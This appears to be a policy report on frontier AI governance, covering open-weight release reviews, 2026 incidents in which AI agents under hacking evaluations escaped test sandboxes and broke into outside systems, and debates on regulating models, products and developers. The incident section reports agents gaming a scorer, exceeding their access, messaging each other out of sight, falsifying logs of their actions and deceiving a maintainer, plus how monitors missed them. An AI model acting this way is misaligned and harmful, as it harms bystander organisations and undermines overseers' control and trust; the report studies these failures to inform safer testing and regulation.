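DeepSeek's review of models before open release depends heavily on the company's own judgement. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams including management, safety, legal and product, and can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. Businesses subject to laws such as the EU's AI Act may still have to run their own tests on downloaded weights before high-risk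 uses.

Z.AI developed its framework with Concordia AI. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. They also recommend that developers periodically review the combined effect of successive releases. Their framework allows full release when the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious retraining, allows only restricted or staged release when the risk is tolerable only with further protections, and prohibits release when a model crosses a red line.

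Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, and more people then got access through the company's service. Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until then, it could still have corrected or withdrawn the model. DeepSeek's policy also includes considering a phased rollout at L2. The company promises a statement with each new model on the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing the model, but it does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models.

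## Models that broke into outside systems during testing in 2026

Before a developer releases a model, testers try to find out what it can do without safeguards. In 2026 some of these tests caused harm. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported three break-ins on 30 July. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident in its own testing, and Meta made a disclosure early that month.

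The tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were hacking exercises. In most of them, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, from a practice system.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never meant to release, on a set of 898 hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent (a copy of a model working on one task) was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and could install software only through an internal service. From 8 July, agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in that service. They also used the service to leave one another messages.

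Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had already disclosed that the agents used four accounts on other services (OpenAI, 2026). By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

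Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion, announced it on 16 July, and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. It acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to the message board again, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents then overloaded the software service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents got out again the next day. The leaders in charge of the response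 had not understood the significance of the messages.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Some agents declined to take part. One agent hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, but continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

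### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and within a day had found three incidents, involving six runs, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 27 July it notified Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments it had used, and contacted the three affected organisations. It had reached two of them by 30 July, and neither had noticed the break-in.

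The review had missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting records for outside investigators, Anthropic found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its September assessment (Anthropic, 2026).

| Model | What it reached | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
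| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Other organisations' systems | Broke in after it was unable to abandon its task |
| Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target, including several hundred rows of live data | Identified the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious package it had published, then a security company's database | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
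| Internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Opus 4.7 also deleted some of the company's records. The public registry's security systems removed the malicious package after it had been online for about an hour.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

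In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents reused accounts it had set up.

Security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It later notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and other affected parties. AISI found that no real-world harm had resulted, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

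AISI's rate was ten in 122 runs, or about one in 12, while Anthropic's initial review found six in 141,006, or one in 23,501. These rates are not comparable, because every AISI run had internet access and Anthropic's count covers many kinds of test. Even the lower rate matters when a company runs hundreds of thousands of tests.

### Testing without safeguards

Developers turn off classifiers during hacking tests because the results would otherwise largely reflect the classifiers. To decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, developers need to know its full ability. OpenAI had also reduced its models' tendency to refuse hacking requests. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring.

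This left isolation from the internet as the main barrier, and OpenAI's agents broke through it. In Anthropic's tests, a misunderstanding with Irregular had left a connection open, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. AISI had removed the barrier on purpose, so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it was also unclear how each side expected the tests with internet access to run.

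Later experiments suggest that the missing safeguards would have helped. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate may be too favourable because OpenAI made it with hindsight. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first reported.

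A monitor can make the same mistake as the model it checks. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

### Faults in the tests and in the models

OpenAI blamed four behaviours: cheating to get a high score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the right flag, but believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so days of further hacking gained them nothing. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the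 agents attacked Hugging Face more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had behaved reasonably given what they had been told. By September it had found "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model's behavior did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also regretted relying so heavily on the model's own statements about what it believed.

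The research model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the incident, so its original decision to stop was less reassuring than it had first seemed. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

AISI attributed its incident to a hard task, persistent agents, open internet access and the lack of explicit limits on what the agents could do online. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

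All three organisations found faults in both the tests and the models. An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports a link between the models' behaviour and flaws in their training. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that let it earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree, but the company suspects that flaws it failed to remove from their training contributed to the real incidents.

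### Repairs and rules for outside testers

OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and paused part of the training of its latest models. On 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it trains or tests that model with access to tools. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The company is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken.

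Anthropic paused its hacking tests and added a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to:

- run the model in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify this before every test
- first have the model try to escape, under close supervision
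- confirm that the task has a solution
- state what the model may and may not do, as an instruction such as "You should not access the internet"
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end any run that goes out of bounds

The wording of the instructions matters because Claude had been told it had no internet access. This was false and may have made real systems look simulated. An instruction not to use the internet would have still applied with the connection open. Anthropic follows the same practices in its own tests and will consider internet access only if both it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits.

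AISI now requires a specific reason for granting internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. With these changes, testers can still leave the classifiers off and measure a model's full hacking ability.

### Outside reviews and questions from Congress

Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, published their review on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the reviewers said it made no important redactions beyond those they noted. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

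The review did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. It therefore offers little independent evidence about why the company missed the warnings in May and June. The reviewers also said that when making editing decisions, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

Anthropic has given METR wide access, initially for eight weeks, to investigate its four incidents. METR does not appear to have published the results. The October review of Anthropic's Risk Report by Jurkovic and colleagues was a separate project. On 23 October Anthropic published its findings on the AISI incident in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent report.

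In a letter of 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions in an earlier letter. He asked how often Anthropic's internal models had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year, which internal systems a model that did so could reach, and whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. He also asked whether the three known incidents were the only ones, and set a deadline of 15 September. In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident and released the Mythos 5 transcript.

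### The limits of product rules

These break-ins happened during testing and did not involve a product. OpenAI's research model was never meant to have customers, and the organisations harmed were bystanders. A rule that applied only once a company sold a chatbot or coding tool would have come too late, and would have protected customers rather than bystanders. To prevent this kind of harm, a rule would have to apply to developers and testers while they are still working on a model.

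Even rules aimed at developers can leave out break-ins that happen during testing. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, would require large developers to report certain serious events, including loss of control. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the duty would apply only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The research exemption in the EU's AI Act also raises the question of whether such break-ins are covered.

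One counterargument is that these were ordinary security failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes Anthropic's four incidents to its supply chain for tests, since the same partner built the environments for all of them. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented them. Unauthorised access to computers is already illegal in the US and the UK, and a company harmed by a careless test might be able to sue. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern, though they showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

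This argument is strongest for the open connection in Anthropic's tests and the alerts that OpenAI failed to escalate, which any competent security programme should catch. It is weaker as a reason to rely on existing law. Criminal laws on hacking mostly concern people who break in knowingly, and nobody at these organisations intended the attacks. Victims can sue only if they know what happened, but the first two organisations Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing until it told them.

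## The dispute over regulating the model or the product

Years before the break-ins of 2026, lawmakers were arguing over whether to regulate AI models or the products built on them. The EU started with rules for particular uses of AI and later added duties for models. California's legislature passed a bill on the largest models, but the governor vetoed it.

### The EU's negotiations, 2021 to 2023

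The European Commission's April 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. Systems for high-risk uses, such as marking exams or assisting in surgery, had to meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the vast majority of AI systems were low-risk, and the proposal did not regulate them.

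A model with many uses had no obvious place in the European Commission's proposed AI Act, which sorted systems into classes of risk. *A law for foundation models*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, objected that the Commission had assumed each system would stay within one class. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* called the proposal "a poor fit for foundation models", as general-purpose models were then usually known. A company that used such a model to mark exams would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, while the model's developer might have had no duties.

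In June 2023 the European Parliament voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a version of the AI Act that placed duties on the developers of foundation models. They would have to assess and reduce risks through design and testing, check their data for bias, and give technical documentation to downstream providers. The recitals of Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) justify these duties mainly on the grounds that other companies could reuse each model in countless systems but had no control over how the developer built it. A developer that offered its model through an API would generally have to keep helping those companies manage risks for as long as it provided the service. Parliament also recognised that the organisation using a high-risk system knows best who will be affected, and may notice risks that nobody foresaw during development.

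Microsoft (2023) emphasized this second point more in a lobbying paper that September. It argued that risks are "most often context and use-case specific", and that a model's developer should have to address only what it reasonably can during design and development.

The negotiations broke down on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy opposed Parliament's approach, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2023), attributed their reversal to pressure from domestic AI companies. In their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the governments wrote that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems". They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which every developer would publish a model card with information such as the model's size, intended use, limitations and red-teaming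 results. There would be no penalties at first, but developers that repeatedly broke the rules and did not correct the problem could later face sanctions. The three governments also opposed a stricter tier for the most powerful models.

The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. Negotiators provisionally settled the question in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December and agreed on the whole Act the next day. All providers of general-purpose models would have to write technical documentation, comply with copyright law and summarise their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to evaluate them, conduct adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

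Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". Parliament got binding duties, and the deal kept the stricter tier. But Parliament had wanted developers of all foundation models to assess and reduce risks, and the deal required this only for the top tier. The deal also kept the three governments' idea of a code, which developers could use to show that they were meeting their legal duties, but not to replace those duties. The Act still has this structure.

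### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), developers would have had to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they did not. Developers would also have needed to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

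The state assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

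These objections support different laws. If small models can be dangerous, a law should cover more models or select them by capability. If the setting in which a model is used matters most, a law should apply to products. The objection about settings is also weaker for the harms that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because a model that can help someone make a weapon could do so even through a tutoring app.

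Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach might be justified if it was based on evidence. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53.

### What only the developer can do

A developer can simultaneously repair every product that uses its service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. If the law had made only the companies building on the model responsible, each would have had to find the weakness and fix it on its own.

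The developer also has the weights and the training records. A company that rents a model can test its answers, but it cannot examine the data, look for flaws in the training or retrain the model to remove a dangerous tendency. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that users will generally be unable to detect or deal with a tendency to deceive that developed during training. The users might be the victims, for example if a model defrauded them, so it would make little sense to hold them responsible for preventing the deception.

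Some risks, such as theft of the weights and break-ins during testing, involve no product. Ball and Ramakrishnan add the example of a developer using its own model to trade on financial markets. A law on uses could cover this trading, but a law on products sold to customers could not.

### One filter or three hundred

Invented numbers can illustrate the argument about repairs. Suppose 300 products use the same model, and each product's maker builds a filter to block help with weapons. Each filter has a 99% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all 300 work is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an attacker who can try every product has about a 95% chance of finding at least one whose filter fails.

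If the developer instead runs a single filter for all 300 products, also with a 99% chance of working, the attacker has only a 1% chance of finding an unprotected product. But if this filter fails, it fails in all 300 products.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one product is unprotected | Average number of unprotected products |
|---|---|---|
| A filter in each product | 95% | 3 |
| One filter on the developer's service | 1% | 3 |
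| Both | 0.95% | 0.03 |

The average number of failures is three in each of the first two arrangements, whether 300 products each have a 1% chance of failing or there is a 1% chance that all 300 fail together. For weapons, the first column of figures matters more, because a determined person will move from product to product. This favours a filter on the developer's service. For harms that grow with the number of people exposed, such as bad medical advice, the average matters more, and a single filter has no advantage. It may be worse, because if every product fails at once, people have no safe one to switch to, and those who deal with the consequences may be overwhelmed.

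Using both arrangements barely reduces the attacker's chances compared with the single filter, but it cuts the average number of unprotected products a hundredfold. This is a reason to place some duties on product makers even if the developer has the main ones.

The 95% figure depends on the filters failing independently. It would be lower if many companies bought the same filter or made the same mistake. But a small company would probably build a worse filter than the developer would, which would raise the figure. A developer can also fail to notice that its filter is off, as Anthropic did for eleven months on its contractor platforms.

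### Harm that depends on context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) presents a more basic objection. A model often cannot determine whether a request is harmful because that depends on information it does not have. For instance, a phishing email may contain only a request to open an attachment before a deadline. The malicious content is in the attachment, which the model is not given, so the model could avoid ever writing a phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

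Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons and disinformation. Someone making a weapon would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites, to be where attackers use the model's output. They make a few exceptions, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

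They would also change the purpose of red-teaming. Since any model can be misused, they think testers should try to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer has little reason to look for a danger it cannot fix.

Anthropic's cases of scientists who evaded its controls partly support this argument, because its classifiers largely allowed the work on venoms and toxins. But the classifiers blocked the chikungunya requests that Anthropic investigated, so a classifier can sometimes detect a dangerous subject even when the user's purpose is unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that laboratory work is the hard part also fits the trial of novices using mid-2025 models, though the claim is less certain for current models.

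The argument is also narrower than the title suggests, because it is mainly about making the model itself refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think monitoring by whoever hosts the model is much more promising. A host may see hundreds of requests from one account, which together reveal far more than any one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring every host to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, whether the model is open or closed. For a model like Fable 5, the host is often the developer, so this part of their argument supports duties on the developer's service, although it counts against relying on refusal training. Vetting users can also supply some of the context a model lacks, because the developer learns who is asking.

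In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, so blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) make a similar distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Upstream safety covers questions such as whether a model can explain how to make a bomb or evade human control. Downstream safety is about a particular use, much as engineers assess a self-driving car for the roads, speed limits and weather it will encounter. Passing one kind of test is little evidence of passing the other, since a model that never helps with weapons may still judge loan applications unfairly.

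The break-ins of 2026 are further from Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern, which is misuse, because no malicious user was involved.

Dividing duties between developers and product makers can leave gaps. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, notes that the AI Act does not require providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk to monitor those models after release. It also does not require these providers and the companies that build on their models to tell each other about serious incidents. If a fault in such a model harmed one company's customers, other companies using the model might never hear about it.

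### Training compute as a measure of danger

A law on models must specify which models it covers. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives several reasons for basing this on training compute, the number of calculations needed to train a model. Compute correlates strongly with ability among models of a given type, and it is fairly easy to measure. A high threshold also exempts developers who cannot afford a large training run. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can track the resources such a run requires and roughly predict what the new model will be able to do.

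However, Caputo also sees growing evidence that developers are relying less on ever larger initial training runs. OpenAI released o1 in the same month that Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It had trained o1 to reason before answering, and the model did better with more time to think, which training compute does not measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. A system of many small models working together could also be dangerous even if none of them reached the threshold.

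Training compute is also hard to define. A developer might use 7 × 10²⁵ calculations for its final training run and another 4 × 10²⁵ on failed runs and on generating artificial training data. The model would exceed SB 1047's threshold if all 1.1 × 10²⁶ calculations counted, but not if only the final run did. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states could answer such questions differently, and that companies would have an incentive to keep their models just under the threshold.

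One reply is that a threshold only has to identify models worth examining. If it catches a harmless model, the developer runs some unnecessary tests. This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers too many models, but it does not address dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

Lawmakers could also define the covered models by their abilities. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and lets the Commission amend the thresholds as technology changes. The Center wants the US Congress to have CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, develop a definition based on the abilities that create the risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought a model under the law. Outside testing would reduce this problem,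 but the testers would still need a way to choose which models to test.

### Costs to small and open developers

In their 2023 paper, France, Germany and Italy argued that unnecessary administrative burdens would hinder innovation in Europe and make it harder for European companies to emerge. A fixed compute threshold can make this problem worse over time because, as computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to train models above the threshold, even though such models are no longer among the most advanced. The $100 million condition was added to Wiener's bill to deal with this.

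Developers of open-weight models lose control of a model once they release it. SB 1047's shutdown requirement allowed for this by covering only models under the developer's direct control. But a law that required developers to prevent serious misuse might force them to filter the training data or keep the weights private. For most models, this would sacrifice the benefits of openness for little gain in safety. The stricter treatment would reflect a real difference in risk for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on the UK's hacking tests.

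Rules for products also impose burdens, and can impose them on far more companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs or services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Companies would also have had to answer technical questions about AI systems that even experts might struggle to answer.

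A duty on the developer can avoid some of this duplication. If 10,000 companies build on the same model, the developer can document the model's abilities and limitations once and share the results with all of them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act's documentation duties are meant to help downstream companies understand a model and meet their own obligations. Each company would still have to assess its own use of the model.

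### Regulating the developer as an organisation

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers at the company level. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop the most advanced systems. The law would therefore avoid burdening start-ups, and regulators with little technical expertise could concentrate on a few companies.

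Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with how the US regulates medicines and banks. It makes sense to approve each drug, because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory seldom makes it more dangerous. Regulators supervise the bank rather than each financial product, because a failure in the bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. Fable 5's risk, for example, depends on classifiers that Anthropic keeps changing.

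This approach also avoids having to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. A company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or using. The approach would cover Anthropic's internal Model 2 as readily as Fable 5. It would also cover practices that are not properties of any model, such as checking employees and protecting secret training methods. Regulators could also consider models in combination. A skilled agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with that knowledge could be more dangerous together than either would be alone.

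A company might try to escape the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law can already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to developers below the threshold, but recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. The spread of hacking abilities is already a practical problem. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are public, and neither an American law on models nor one on developers could easily have stopped a Chinese company from publishing them.

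The EU has moved slightly towards supervising companies as a whole. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*, changes agreed in 2026 clarify the AI Office's powers to supervise products whose provider also developed the underlying model. The same regulator can then examine both a company's chatbot and the model behind it.

American proposals differ on who should write and enforce the rules. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This protection would give developers a reason to join, but victims would lose a possible source of compensation even if the certifier had been too lenient.

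A stricter version would be a self-regulatory organisation whose rules had the force of law for all leading developers. Companies could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. According to an article in Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering such a body. Critics expect the industry to capture the organisation or its rules to stifle development. The article proposes to prevent both through the organisation's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency.

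None of these proposals specifies how safe a developer must be. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. If a law only requires a company to publish and follow a safety policy, the company can comply by writing a weaker policy.

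## The EU Code of Practice and its enforcement

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, the large-scale harms that such models could cause. The Act states these duties briefly, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one detailed way to meet them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

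### Which models the Act covers

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed bill. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its test results, its number of users and the tools it can use.

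The experts who drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, most of them far from the most advanced. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider thresholds based on capability, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

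Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Article 55 does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

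### Setting limits before release

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. Suppose a company that has signed the Code is training a model with 4 × 10²⁵ calculations. It first writes a framework that describes how it will assess risks, which risks it will accept, what protections it will add at each risk level, and who is responsible. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

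The company then identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights or public health. For each risk it writes scenarios, gathers evidence from outside the model (such as past incidents and expert interviews), tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".

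Testers must try to bring out the model's full ability, using at least the skill and resources of a relevant attacker. They must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days long enough for most evaluations.

The company compares the results with limits it has already set. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. Anthropic signed the Code, so it needs tiers for cyberattacks and manipulation, although its own policy has no threshold for either.

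The company must also leave a safety margin. Suppose it has set a tier at 60% on a test of hacking ability, and the model scores 56%. If such tests have underestimated earlier models by about 5 percentage points, the company should treat the model as having reached the tier. The margin must also allow for safeguards that someone circumvents or switches off, as happened to Anthropic's biological classifiers on its contractor platforms.

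If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not continue to develop, sell or use the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. The Code has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. As written, this is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, under which most commitments to pause depend on what competitors do. The company still defines what is acceptable, but it must justify its criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

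### Safeguards and the security goal

The company can choose its own safety measures, such as training data filters, classifiers, refusal training or access limited to vetted users. These measures must be robust enough, including against jailbreaks and retraining, for how it plans to release the model.

The security rules are more specific and require the company to set a Security Goal that names "the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against". The goal must cover insiders, other expected attackers and outside groups unconnected to a state. Samwald and colleagues define the outside groups as "roughly comparable to ten experienced, professional individuals in cybersecurity", who spend "several months with a total budget of up to EUR 1 million". These attackers have "major pre-existing cyberattack infrastructure" but no initial access to the company. They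 resemble the criminal groups that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop.

Insiders include senior managers, disgruntled employees, spies who have taken jobs at the company, and AI models that try to copy their own weights. The Code therefore appears stricter than ASL-3, which excludes sophisticated insiders. The measures listed in the Code include a register of every device that holds the weights, strong encryption, background checks and sandboxes around models. The company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

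### The Model Report and other deadlines

Before release, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results. The report is close to a safety case, although the company need not set it out as a structured argument.

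| Task | Deadline in the Code |
|---|---|
| Approve the framework | "no later than four weeks" after notifying the Commission, and "no later than two weeks" before release |
| Give the AI Office the full framework | "within five business days" of approval |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | "by the time they place a model on the market" |
| Update the report on one of the company's most capable models | "at least every six months", with some exceptions |
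| Reassess the framework | "every 12 months", or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |

If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still provide an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office could therefore receive most of the test results three weeks after customers get the model. The Code never requires the company to wait for the AI Office's approval.

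The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. Officials can therefore see evidence that the public cannot, including the kind that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment in November. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### Reporting serious incidents

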